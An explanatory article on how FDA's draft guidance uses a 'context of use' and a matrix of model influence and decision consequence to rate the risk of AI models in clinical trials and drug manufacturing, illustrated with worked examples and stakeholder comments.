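# Context of use and the risk of AI models in clinical trials

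## What a context of use is and where the idea came from

A context of use is a written description of an AI model's role in drug development. It covers what the model predicts, which question the prediction helps answer, and what other evidence bears on the answer. Drug regulators rate the risk of the role as described, so the same model can be low risk in one part of a clinical trial and high risk in another.

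*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a hypothetical experimental drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after the dose. For the next trial, the company wants to use a model to predict, from lab values and other baseline characteristics, which participants can safely go home. FDA rates this use as high risk because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and a participant it misclassifies could fall ill far from treatment. Now suppose (this variation is not FDA's) that everyone stays in hospital and staff use the same prediction only to plan the order of routine blood tests. The model and its error rate are the same, but a mistake would do little harm because help is at hand.

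### What a trial has to establish

The company in this example is the sponsor, meaning the company or institution responsible for a trial or a drug application. A sponsor has to show the regulator that a drug works and is safe enough, and it usually shows that the drug works by running a randomised trial. Participants are assigned at random to receive either the new drug or a control treatment, often a placebo or the existing standard of care. The two groups are then alike on average in everything except the treatment, including characteristics that nobody thought to measure. The endpoint is the outcome the trial measures to judge the treatment, such as survival or a symptom score after twelve weeks. The treatment effect is the difference in the endpoint that the drug causes, and the simplest estimate is the average in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

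That estimate moves about by chance, so a trial can mislead in two directions. The type I error is the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect. Sponsors commonly allow a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists and aim for 80 or 90 percent power, and between them these choices fix the size of the trial. For two equal groups and an endpoint measured on a continuous scale, the number of participants needed in each group is roughly

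n = 2σ² (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the endpoint among participants, δ is the effect the sponsor wants to be able to detect, α is the type I error, 1 − β is the power, and the two z terms are the corresponding points on the normal curve. With α at 5 percent and power at 90 percent, the bracket is 1.96 + 1.28, and its square is about 10.5. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the sponsor hopes for an effect of 4 points, the trial needs 132 people per group. Bring the standard deviation down to 8 and 85 are enough.

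Much of the interest in prediction models comes from this arithmetic, because a good forecast of how each participant would have fared can account for part of the variation. But a model can also bias the comparison in the drug's favour, which raises the type I error in a way the formula does not capture.

Trials also differ in how much depends on their results. Early trials look for a tolerable dose and signs of harm, while a pivotal trial supplies the main evidence that the drug works. FDA calls a trial's protocol, or plan, pivotal if the sponsor intends that trial to be its main evidence of efficacy in a marketing application (the request for permission to sell the drug), according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's proposed commitments to industry. A mistaken conclusion from a pivotal trial can put an ineffective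 drug on the market, whereas one from an early trial usually has to survive another trial before it affects anyone outside the research.

### From biomarkers to metal implants

The phrase "context of use" is older than any rule about AI. Drug regulators first needed it for qualification, the procedure by which they accept a tool or method once for any suitable drug programme, so that each sponsor does not have to justify it again. Because regulators cannot inspect each future use of a qualified tool, they have to write down its limits in advance. Many of these tools are biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a biological process or of a response to treatment. In 2008, for example, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted seven proteins in urine as signs of kidney damage, but only for detecting drug injury in rat studies, alongside the standard blood tests. Congress put the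 term into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, defining it in effect as the circumstances in which sponsors and reviewers are to use the tool.

The phrase also has a separate origin in engineering. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for judging computer models of medical devices. Pras Pathmanathan, a senior scientist at FDA, explained the two terms in the agency's webinar for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024). Verification checks whether the software solves the model's equations correctly and how large the numerical error is, and it needs no real-world data. Such data is needed for validation, which checks whether the model matches reality.

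Neither check establishes how accurate a model needs to be. If a simulation of stresses in a metal implant is off by a tenth, whether that matters depends on what the manufacturer wants to conclude from it. So under V&V 40, the manufacturer takes three steps before any testing, and they concern the decision more than the software. The manufacturer first states a question of interest, which must be about the world and not about the model. Pathmanathan's example was whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loading. The manufacturer then states the context of use, defined here as the model's role and scope in answering that question. In the example, the manufacturer estimates the safety margin from the simulation and physical fatigue tests together. Finally, the manufacturer considers model risk, the possibility that the model's results lead to a wrong decision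 and so to harm.

The risk then determines how rigorous the manufacturer's testing must be. The engineers set out levels of rigour for each aspect of the testing. For the number of physical samples to compare with the simulation, for example, the levels are one sample, several samples, and a statistically meaningful number. A medium risk can justify the middle level.

The term took on a different role when engineers adopted it in V&V 40. In qualification, a context of use defines where a sponsor may rely on a tool without having to justify it again. In V&V 40, it is the first input to a risk assessment, and it must state what other evidence will be used, because a simulation that supplements a bench test can do less harm than one that replaces it. Later rules for AI in drug trials mainly follow the V&V 40 meaning, but the older meaning still applies when a regulator qualifies an AI tool.

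The webinar took its title from a final guidance that FDA (2023) had issued that November for physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models of devices. The guidance extends the V&V 40 standard, which, according to FDA's Pathmanathan, implicitly assumes that a manufacturer will validate a model with planned, well-controlled bench experiments. Bench experiments suit some problems very well, such as modeling how a metal implant heats up during an MRI scan, where testing the model on patients would be very difficult. But manufacturers also have other support for their models, including animal data, clinical data and comparisons between a simulated population and a real one. The guidance therefore introduced the general concept of "credibility evidence", in eight categories, and a nine-step procedure in which the manufacturer plans how to gather the evidence, preferably discusses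 the plan with FDA, and only then carries it out.

The guidance did not cover machine learning. Pathmanathan described a spectrum with models fitted to plentiful data at one end and models derived from known laws at the other, and said that the guidance covered only the second kind, or the law-based components of a hybrid. At the end of 2023, FDA therefore had a worked-out method for assessing a simulated implant but no equivalent for a predictive model trained on patient records.

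### What FDA kept and what it had to add

The 2025 document, which is still a draft, was FDA's attempt to fill that gap for drugs. According to a footnote, the first three steps of its new procedure were informed by three sections of V&V 40, which cover the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk. The footnote adds that engineers developed the standard for physics-based models of devices and that FDA was borrowing its high-level concepts. FDA kept the definition of context of use almost word for word, as the specific role and scope of the AI model in addressing a question of interest. It also kept the method for assessing model risk, which combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequence of a wrong decision. The draft defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for one particular context of use, so a sponsor cannot establish it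 for one use and assume it holds for another.

These parts could carry over with little change because they describe a decision, and the decision is much the same whether a differential equation or a neural network informs it. In *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues similarly argue that a prediction can replace a measurement only if, in all practical cases, it stays within an acceptable distance of what the measurement would have shown, and that the context sets that distance.

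The evidence is different for a learned model. Engineers verify a program by comparing it with written equations, but a learned model usually has no such equations. Its code can run without errors while its predictions are wrong, for example because the training data contained few patients like those in the trial. FDA names four difficulties of this kind.

The first difficulty is that datasets vary in quality, size and representativeness, each of which can introduce bias. FDA says the data should be "fit for use", meaning relevant (with the key variables and enough representative participants) and reliable (accurate, complete and traceable). Second, it may be hard to work out how a complex model reaches its conclusions, so the submission should explain in detail how the developers built it. Third, the uncertainty of an individual output can be hard to quantify or explain, and FDA offers no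 general remedy for this in its list of difficulties. Finally, performance can change when the inputs drift away from the training data. In the hospital example, this could happen if new trial sites measured the same lab values with different equipment. FDA therefore asks for maintenance over the model's life, which a simulation of a fixed implant design would seldom need to the same degree.

Many machine-learning researchers call the data they use to choose between candidate models "validation" data. To an engineer trained on V&V 40, validation means comparing a model with independent observations, which is nearly the opposite. FDA calls the data used to choose between models "tuning" data rather than "validation" data.

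The draft's procedure has seven steps. The sponsor (1) defines the question of interest, (2) defines the context of use, (3) assesses the model risk, (4) develops a plan to establish the model's credibility for that use, (5) carries out the plan, (6) documents the results and any departures from the plan, and (7) determines whether the model is adequate for the context of use. FDA gives worked examples for only the first three steps, explaining that the right evidence depends on details of a drug programme that a hypothetical case cannot capture. This is a fair reason, but it leaves sponsors without worked examples when the expensive work begins.

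The procedure does not cover AI used to discover drugs. It also does not cover AI used for operational tasks, such as allocating resources or drafting a submission, as long as those tasks do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

### How much AI reaches the agency

FDA wrote the draft after it had already begun reviewing submissions that used AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* traces the draft to an expert workshop in December 2022, more than 800 comments on a May 2023 discussion paper, and the experience of FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) with over 500 submissions containing AI components between 2016 and 2023.

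Most of those arrived late in the period. Hao Zhu, who directed CDER's pharmacometrics division, counted three such submissions in 2018 and 170 in 2022 (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components*). By October 2025 the total since 2016 had passed 1,000, according to Gabriel Innes, an FDA official for data science and AI policy (quoted in Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA officials*). Innes counted 248 investigational new drug applications (requests for permission to test a drug in people) with AI elements in 2024 alone. Taken at face value, these figures mean that CDER received about as many AI submissions in the two years or so after 2023 as in the previous eight.

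These figures are rough, though. Henderson warns in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that counting methods differ so much between analyses that the numbers show little more than the direction of the trend. An "AI component" can also be anything from a tool for selecting patients to a monitor of side effects after approval, so the totals don't show how many models strongly influenced a decision about a drug.

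### Legal standing and present status

The draft is not binding. FDA marks every page "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would only make recommendations. In the agency's guidances, "should" means that something is suggested, and a sponsor may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. Sponsors still have a practical reason to follow the draft, because FDA also judges the marketing application, and a sponsor that has ignored the agency's published thinking has to persuade its reviewers some other way. Henderson therefore advises companies to follow the draft's logic now rather than wait for the final text.

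FDA (2025) announced the draft in the Federal Register on 7 January 2025 and took comments until 7 April. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*, reported that commenters wanted clearer terms, a clearer account of risk assessment and rules on when to approach the agency. They also asked who is responsible for a model that a sponsor buys from a vendor, and how the scheme applies to generative AI. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, Anindita Saha of FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence told a conference in June 2026 that the agency had received over 1,400 comments and was working through them to finalise the document.

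FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, the running list of new drug guidances, shows no final version of the guidance from January to 20 October 2026. The only AI title in the February edition of FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) is on quality in drug manufacturing. In July the centre added a supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (2026). The supplement could matter for trials, but software assurance concerns whether a system performs as intended, which is a narrower question than how far a decision may rely on it.

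The 2025 draft's absence from the agenda does not mean that FDA has dropped it. FDA says the agenda lists first drafts and guidances under revision, so a straightforward final version would probably not appear there, and CDER can depart from the list anyway. At most, the omission suggests that the centre had no plan to publish a second draft this year.

Changes in FDA leadership make it harder to guess when the final guidance will appear. Commissioner Marty Makary and the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had both left by July 2026. Bilodeau (2026), *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes Tala Fakhouri, CDER's named contact for the draft in January 2025, as saying it is unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. Kyle Diamantas, who followed Makary as acting commissioner and called AI a top priority, is now leaving too, and Sara Brenner will take over the post again,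 according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The final guidance may also have a different title, because since 16 November 2026 the FDA has used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents (FDA, 2026). It does so under an executive order that leaves the wording and force of existing guidance unchanged.

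## How a context of use is written

In the first two steps of FDA's procedure, a sponsor turns a problem in its trial into a description that a reviewer can rate. In step 1 the sponsor writes, usually in a single sentence, the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model's output will help to settle. In step 2 the sponsor writes the context of use, which states what the sponsor will model, how it will use the output, and whether it will also use other information, such as animal or clinical studies, to answer the question.

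### Drug A and Drug B

In FDA's hospital example, the earlier trials of Drug A showed that some participants were at low risk of the life-threatening reaction. The sponsor therefore proposes to send low-risk participants in the new study home after the dose and monitor them as outpatients. FDA's question of interest is which participants "can be considered low risk and do not need inpatient monitoring" after the dose.

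The sponsor could ask this question even without a model, since physicians could answer it with a checklist or a rule drawn from the earlier trials. "How accurately does the model predict the reaction?" would be a poor question of interest, because it is about the model and its answer doesn't determine which participants can go home. In step 3, FDA wants the sponsor to judge the consequence of a wrong decision from the question alone, ignoring how it uses the model. The sponsor can't do that if the question is about the model.

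In the context of use, the model's role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups. Its scope is the whole decision about who stays in hospital, since nothing else determines it. This is one of the two reasons FDA rates the model's risk as high.

FDA's other example is Drug B, an injectable drug in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. The question of interest is "Do vials of Drug B meet established fill volume specifications?", and the model's role is to detect deviations in volume. The manufacturer writes into the scope that staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model is not the only basis for releasing the product. In *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (2025), a podcast from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the lawyer Kyle Dolinsky describes scope more simply, as whether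 the output is "the bottom line" or people use it together with other information.

### Rewriting a vague statement

Suppose the sponsor of Drug A had written only "AI will support patient monitoring." A reviewer could not rate the model's risk from that sentence, because it could describe a model that decides which patients can go home or one that helps nurses plan blood tests.

FDA asks for a detailed description of the context of use but does not list which details to include. Its own example omits the threshold for low risk, when the model runs, who discharges the participant and what outpatient monitoring involves. The details below are invented to show what a reviewer would learn from each.

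The first addition is the population, which is adults in the phase 2 study of Drug A. A reviewer can now ask whether these people resemble the ones whose data the developers used. If the earlier trials enrolled no one over 65 and the new one includes 80-year-olds, the developers had little data on how older people react.

The context of use then lists the model's inputs, such as age, weight, kidney function and liver enzymes, and names the laboratory that does the measurements. This list also helps a reviewer spot missing inputs before seeing any of the model's test results. For example, a reviewer can see a gap if most of the earlier reactions occurred in people taking a particular second medicine but the list doesn't include medication.

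The sponsor should define the output just as precisely. "Risk" could mean the probability of a reaction, its likely severity or a participant's rank among the others. The sponsor should also state the period the prediction covers, because a model that predicts reactions over a week is not quite suited to a question about the first 24 hours.

When the model runs determines whether its inputs are available and whether anyone can still act on the result. It can also affect who enters the trial, since staff who saw the risk scores before enrolling people might quietly keep the riskier ones out. *FDA's evolving regulatory framework for AI use*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns of bias when researchers use outcome-predicting tools too early in a study or use them to assign participants to groups.

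The context of use should also state the threshold for predicted risk, because the threshold defines "low risk", which FDA's question of interest leaves undefined. If 25 of 500 participants will have the reaction, a sponsor using a threshold of 2 percent might send 300 people home, 3 of whom would react there. With a threshold of 5 percent, it might send 400 home, 7 of whom would react there. Four more people would fall seriously ill away from the hospital, even though the model and any statistic that measures how well it ranks participants would be the same.

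The last two details are who acts on the output and what else that person sees, and they only make sense together. Requiring a physician to approve each discharge is little safeguard if the physician sees only the words "low risk" and so has no grounds to disagree. ACRO (2025), an association of companies that run trials for sponsors, complained in its comment to FDA that the agency mentions human oversight of models without showing how a sponsor might structure it. Until FDA does, sponsors have to specify the arrangement themselves.

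With all seven details, the statement might read:

> In the phase 2 study of Drug A, a model will estimate each adult participant's probability of the known life-threatening reaction in the 24 hours after dosing. It will use age, weight, kidney function and liver enzymes, which the central laboratory will measure the day before dosing. Staff will run the model once, on the morning of dosing, after randomisation. The study physician will send home every participant with a probability below 2 percent, and a nurse will telephone them every four hours. All others will stay in hospital for 24 hours. The physician will base this decision only on the model's estimate.

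The final sentence is important because it sets the scope. If the sponsor replaced it with "The physician will also examine each participant and review the medical history, and may keep anyone in hospital," the role, inputs and threshold would stay the same, but the scope would change, and a reviewer would have to reassess the model's influence.

The context of use statement should describe a decision, not the software, so it leaves out the model's architecture and accuracy figures. FDA asks for those in the credibility assessment plan, which is step 4.

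### Too broad or too narrow

A broad context of use can increase the evidence a sponsor needs, even though it seems to leave room for later ideas. Suppose the sponsor writes that the model "will predict adverse reactions to Drug A to inform the care of trial participants". This covers discharge, blood tests and changes of dose. A cautious reviewer would have to rate the statement by the most dangerous use it allows, so the sponsor would need demanding evidence for uses it may never have planned. Testing the model at the 2 percent cut-off for discharge would also provide little evidence about whether the same predictions can guide dosing.

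A statement can also be so narrow that it no longer applies after an ordinary change. If it names one hospital, one make of laboratory analyser and one software release, it doesn't cover a second hospital. It is better to name the conditions that affect performance. If the analyser matters, the statement can specify how closely a new machine's results must match the old one's.

A more serious kind of narrowness arises when a sponsor divides one decision among several models. One model might estimate the risk, a second turn the estimate into a recommended length of stay, and a third draw up the discharge list. The sponsor could truthfully say that each model's output is only one contribution to the decision, even though participants go home based on the three models' outputs with no other check. ACRO pointed out that FDA does not say whether a sponsor should assess risk for each linked model,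 for the whole chain, or both. It asked FDA to let sponsors choose, provided they explain their reasons. According to Al-Faruque, the drug-industry group PhRMA also asked how FDA would evaluate systems made of several models, and asked it to define "model".

The flexibility ACRO prefers has a drawback here, because sponsors who may choose the unit have some incentive to choose the one that gives the lowest rating. The question of interest partly addresses this, because discharge is one question however many models contribute to the answer. A sponsor that writes one context of use for the whole chain shows the chain's combined scope.

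### Intended use and medical devices

The term "context of use" sounds similar to "intended use", which in American law means the purpose that those responsible for a product's labelling objectively intend it to serve. Intended use helps determine whether a product is a medical device. Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a device unless a statutory exclusion applies. The 21st Century Cures Act, for example, excluded administrative software for health care facilities. FDA notes that an AI model in a drug trial may be a device, depending on its intended use, but the draft does not cover how to determine this.

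Intended use determines which law applies to a product, while the context of use determines how much evidence a sponsor needs before relying on an output. A single program can need both analyses, and the result of one does not determine the result of the other.

According to Hogan Lovells, software that reminds participants to take their medicine is unlikely to have to meet device requirements. But software that uses a microphone to detect a worsening cough in people with chronic lung disease, and alerts staff so that they can start a pre-specified treatment, may well be a regulated device. If a device needs FDA authorisation but lacks it, the trial must follow the rules for investigational devices as well as those for the drug.

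By this reasoning, the Drug A model could well be a device because its output determines an individual's care, though FDA does not say that it is one. By contrast, a model that fills in missing endpoint values after the last participant has finished the trial guides nobody's treatment, so it is probably not a device, but it could change whether the drug appears to work.

An authorised device is not necessarily validated for the way a trial uses it. According to Hogan Lovells, FDA has asked whether researchers had sufficiently validated a diagnostic tool for its use in the trial, even when the tool did not involve AI.

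### The two exclusions

Before writing a context of use, a sponsor has to know whether FDA's draft guidance applies to its model. The draft covers AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decision-making about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Franklin, Dworkin and Cowlishaw (2025), in *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance*, point out that "regulatory decision-making" includes both the agency's own rulings and actions that sponsors take under its rules. The draft can therefore apply to a model that never appears in a submission, if the sponsor keeps records about it that an inspector can ask to see.

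FDA leaves out drug discovery, such as predicting how a protein folds. It gives no reason, but an obvious one is that a compound a model picks still has to go through laboratory, animal and human testing, where a bad pick will usually fail. The exclusion depends on how a model is used. If a company uses a toxicity model to choose among a thousand candidate compounds, that is discovery. If it later uses the same model's predictions in place of some animal studies, that is one of the uses FDA lists as covered by the draft.

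FDA also leaves out operational efficiencies, such as internal workflows and writing submissions, but only when they don't affect safety, quality or the reliability of a study's results. The safer reading is that even these activities must meet that condition. The wording could also mean that they are always exempt, but then the condition would not limit any of the examples FDA names.

Recruitment shows how much the details of a context of use matter. When the draft was new, Hogan Lovells did not expect FDA to closely regulate AI that matches patients to trials using health records, registries or social media, because such matching typically has no effect on how the trial runs afterwards. This is persuasive when staff check each person the software suggests against the entry criteria, because a wrong suggestion then wastes only an hour of someone's time.

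But staff cannot check people the software never suggests. If it tends to miss older patients, the trial will enrol fewer of them. Randomisation still makes the two groups comparable, so the estimated effect is valid for those who took part, but it may be a poor guide to the effect in older people. FDA does not say whether this counts as affecting the reliability of results. The case is clearer when a model itself decides who is eligible, for instance by reading heart tracings to keep out people the drug could harm. If no clinician checks its readings, the model affects safety and the exclusion does not apply.

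Hogan Lovells puts data cleaning among the routine tasks that FDA is unlikely to regulate closely, but still advises sponsors to validate software that removes duplicate records before they use it on trial data. Cleaning can change a trial's result. In an invented trial with 100 people per group, the control group improves by 2 points on average. In the treated group, 90 people also improve by 2 points and 10 improve by 30, so the treated average is 4.8 and the estimated effect is 2.8. If a cleaning program mistakes the ten large improvements for typing errors and deletes them, the estimated effect is zero. If the program only flags those values for staff to check against the original records, the result changes only if the staff make a mistake too. The exclusion plausibly covers flagging but not deletion without review.

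Drafting is the easiest of the three to exclude, because FDA names it as out of scope. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that Tala Fakhouri also described regulatory authoring as out of scope at a conference in December 2025. Fakhouri had worked on AI policy at CDER and had since moved to the research company Parexel. A program that turns finished tables into paragraphs for a statistician to check raises little difficulty. If the program also decides which side effects count as serious, or calculates the figures in the tables, it is producing safety data, even if the sponsor calls the task drafting.

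Software that seems purely operational can also hurt people directly. Hogan Lovells cites an August 2024 warning letter in which FDA faulted a research centre over an "electronic dispensing algorithm" that lacked safeguards against errors. A child in the study received about ten times the maximum daily dose. The law firm treats the case as a lesson for AI, though such an algorithm could be a few fixed rules rather than AI.

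### What commenters said about the boundary

Dolinsky counted 113 comments on the draft's public docket, FDA-2024-D-4689, on 21 August 2025. FDA later gave a figure of over 1,400, but it may have counted the separate points within each submission. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the main themes were generative AI, outside vendors and requests for more examples. The exclusions were not a main theme, and ACRO did not discuss them in its letter. Commenters who addressed the boundary mostly supported it but wanted it firmer.

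PhRMA agreed with leaving out models that do not affect safety, quality or reliability, and asked FDA to add that such models lie outside its regulatory authority. That addition would go much further than the exclusion, which means only that FDA is not offering advice on those models in this draft. A statement about authority could limit what FDA's inspectors may examine. PhRMA's version would also require someone to establish first that a model has no such effect. To know that a data-cleaning program cannot affect a trial's results, for example, the sponsor has to work out what the program does to the data and who checks it, which is most of what goes into a context of use.

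The biotechnology group BIO also supported both exclusions. It asked FDA to state that sponsors need not submit a credibility assessment plan or report for models with little or no risk. This would settle many borderline cases without a ruling on whether they are "operational", because the sponsor would only have to describe the use briefly and rate its risk. It would work only if FDA trusted the sponsor's rating.

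CHPA (2025), which represents makers of over-the-counter medicines, focused on models that inform an outcome without determining it, such as those used for data visualisation, internal quality monitoring and analysing trends after a drug reaches the market. It asked for a decision tree or tiers with examples of low, medium and high risk. Dolinsky expected FDA to add some examples but thought their value would be limited, because an example specific enough to be useful leaves out many other situations.

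The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy commented, as Al-Faruque reported, that FDA seems to have a broad idea of risk in mind when it describes the draft's scope, but that its examples concern risk to patients and not risk to the information behind a regulatory decision. Data cleaning can pose the second kind of risk without the first. The ten deleted values in the invented trial harm no participant, so a sponsor that relied only on the Drug A example might conclude that the program needed no assessment. But the limit on the exclusion refers to the reliability of results, which suggests that the program does need one.

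FDA currently advises sponsors who are in doubt to ask the agency early. Franklin and colleagues advise companies to add a step to their planning checklists to determine whether a proposed AI use will inform any regulatory decision. Fakhouri was less satisfied with FDA's position. She described "gray areas" in running trials and in manufacturing, where AI use may not appear in a submission but FDA inspections still cover it, and said that companies would benefit from more guidance there.

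## How influence and consequence combine into a risk rating

In step 3, the sponsor makes two judgements about the use it has described and combines them into a rating of model risk. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes to answering the question of interest, relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the adverse outcome would be if the decision on that question were wrong. FDA arranges the two as the sides of a matrix, in which risk rises with either one. The sponsor judges influence and consequence independently of each other.

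For Drug A, the model's influence is high because it alone determines who goes home, and the consequence of an error is high because a participant wrongly sent home could die. The model risk is therefore high.

The name "model risk" is slightly misleading because it concerns the decision that the output might lead to, and FDA states that it is "not risk intrinsic to the model". If the sponsor of Drug A switched to a model that made half as many errors, the rating in step 3 would stay the same. The rating also excludes cybersecurity, which FDA tells sponsors to consider separately.

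A formula makes it easier to see what each judgement covers. It is only an illustration, since FDA puts no numbers on its matrix:

expected harm = P(wrong output) × P(wrong decision, given a wrong output) × P(harm, given a wrong decision) × severity of the harm

Model influence is roughly the chance that a wrong output leads to a wrong decision. For Drug A that chance is close to 1, because nobody checks the output against anything else. Decision consequence covers the chance that a wrong decision causes harm, and how severe the harm is. Neither covers the chance that the output is wrong, which the sponsor has to establish later by testing the model. The risk rating determines how demanding those tests should be.

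### Judging the consequence without the model

A sponsor judges the consequence from the question of interest alone. This rule comes from footnote 22 to FDA's definition, where FDA describes the consequence as "outside the scope of the AI model and irrespective of how modeling is used".

If a sponsor changes the model's role but keeps the same question, only the influence can change. Suppose the study physician now examines each participant in the Drug A trial and may keep anyone in hospital. The model's influence falls, but the consequence stays high because sending the wrong person home is just as dangerous, as it would be if the physician used a paper checklist instead of a model.

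Using the model to answer a different question can change both its influence and the consequence of a wrong answer. If all participants stay in hospital and staff use the predictions to plan routine blood tests, the question becomes "In what order should staff take the samples?" A wrong answer would do little harm, so the consequence is low. The model's influence could still be high if nothing else determines the order, or it could also fall if a senior nurse rearranges the list.

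The rule prevents a sponsor from using the same safeguard to lower the risk rating twice. Without it, a sponsor could argue that the consequence is only medium because the physician would catch most bad discharges, and that the influence is also medium because of the physician's judgement.

The rule also means that, for a given question, the sponsor's main way to lower the rating is to add other types of evidence, which reduces the model's influence. FDA lists this as an option when a model is not credible enough for its risk. How much the extra evidence helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the model. Suppose the model misses 10 percent of the participants who will have the reaction, the sponsor adds a checklist that also misses 10 percent, and anyone flagged by either method stays in hospital. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, only 1 percent of the participants who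 will have the reaction go home. If the sponsor built the checklist from the same earlier trials, with the same gaps in the data, both methods could miss the same people, and the figure could stay near 10 percent.

A sponsor could also make the consequence seem lower by rewording the question. "How should the study allocate its hospital beds?" sounds like a question about cost, but for Drug A it is the same decision about who goes home. A reviewer can guard against this by asking what happens to participants if the answer is wrong.

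### Severity, probability and detection

FDA recommends that sponsors consider both the severity and the probability of the adverse outcome, but it doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. In the Drug A example, FDA rates the consequence as high without stating how often the reaction occurs or how often it is fatal. This suggests that a threat to life can be enough for a high rating unless the probability is very small.

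The probability here has to mean the chance of harm once someone has made a wrong decision. If it included the chance of a model error, a sponsor could claim a low consequence because its model was accurate. That would break the footnote's rule and rely on the model's accuracy before anyone had tested it for this use. FDA doesn't say this explicitly, but it is the only reading that fits the rest of the footnote.

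FDA also notes that some risk management tools include detectability, the ability to detect the harm. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, a common engineering method, engineers score each possible fault for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. FDA doesn't say whether sponsors should do something similar for AI models, and refers them to its 2023 guidance on device simulations for more information.

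Detection can affect either side of the matrix, influence or consequence, depending on when it happens. If staff can catch a wrong output before acting on it, they must have other evidence, so the model has less influence. If they can only catch the harm after the decision, detection reduces the consequence only if there is still time to act. A nurse who telephones Drug A participants every four hours would find out about a reaction, but perhaps three hours too late to treat it.

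### The vials of Drug B

FDA's manufacturing example has a different risk rating. In this example, an AI system uses images to check the fill level of every vial of Drug B. The volume in the vial is a critical quality attribute, a property that has to stay within set limits for the product to be acceptable.

FDA rates the consequence as high. If a vial contains too little, a nurse may be unable to withdraw the labelled amount, or may combine several vials to make up one dose, and either can lead to a medication error. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials before releasing each batch. Because of this independent check, FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium. Without the check, the system would be the only basis for release, as the model is for discharge in the Drug A trial, and the same reasoning would make the risk high.

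How much protection the sample gives depends on its size, which FDA doesn't state, and on the share of vials the fault affects. Suppose staff measure 20 vials from a large batch. If a fault has underfilled one vial in ten and the AI system has missed them all, the sample has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one. If the fault affects only one vial in a hundred, the chance is about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰), and staff would have to measure about 300 vials to raise it to 95 percent.

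The sample is a good backup against faults that affect much of a batch, but a poor one against scattered faults, which are the main reason to inspect every vial. The AI system is almost the only check on scattered faults, so a "low" influence rating seems too low. On the other hand, if the manufacturer used to release batches based on the sample alone, a vial that the AI system misses would have reached patients anyway. FDA's short description doesn't settle which view is right. A real manufacturer would have to state the sample size and what the new system replaces.

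### Where two assessors can disagree

Both of FDA's examples have a high consequence, but the model's influence is high in one and low in the other. FDA does not work through a low-risk example or give criteria for where a medium rating begins or ends, so two competent people could rate the same use differently.

In the version of the Drug A trial in which the physician examines each participant, two assessors could both apply FDA's definition correctly and still rate the model's influence differently. One might rate it as medium because the physician has the medical history and can overrule the model. The other might rate it as high because nothing in the history or the examination is known to predict this reaction, so the physician has no real grounds to overrule the model.

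The American Society of Hematology (2025), which represents more than 18,000 clinicians and scientists, made the harshest criticism of step 3 in its comment to FDA. It called the step underdeveloped, unclear and "not actionable in its current form", and said that the terms on the two sides of the matrix are ill defined. This is partly unfair, since FDA does define both terms, and its footnote on consequence is fairly precise. But the draft gives no scale, so a sponsor can learn from it what influence is but not how much influence counts as high.

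### What a matrix can get wrong

Even assessors who agree on every rating can get a misleading result, because a matrix discards information when it turns quantities into categories. In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined tables that combine frequency with severity, which organisations used in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction. National and international standards had encouraged their spread, but Cox found little rigorous research on whether they improved decisions. One mathematical problem Cox described is that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

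The same thing can happen with influence and consequence. Suppose a company measures influence as the percentage of a model's errors that lead to wrong decisions, and consequence as the number of serious injuries per 100 wrong decisions. On both scales, it calls values below 30 low, 30 to 70 medium, and above 70 high. In its matrix, low combined with medium gives a low risk, and medium combined with medium gives a medium risk.

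The company's dosing model has an influence of 28 and a consequence of 68. Every 100 errors it makes lead to 28 wrong decisions and about 19 injuries, and its risk rating is low. The company's discharge model scores 32 on both scales. Every 100 errors it makes lead to 32 wrong decisions and about 10 injuries, but its rating is medium. The company would therefore demand more evidence for the model whose errors do about half as much harm. Leaving the numbers out, as FDA does, would make this mistake harder to notice but would not prevent it.

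A single rating can also cover very different risks. In the invented Drug A figures from the previous section, a threshold of 2 percent led to 3 reactions away from the hospital and a threshold of 5 percent led to 7. The matrix rates both high.

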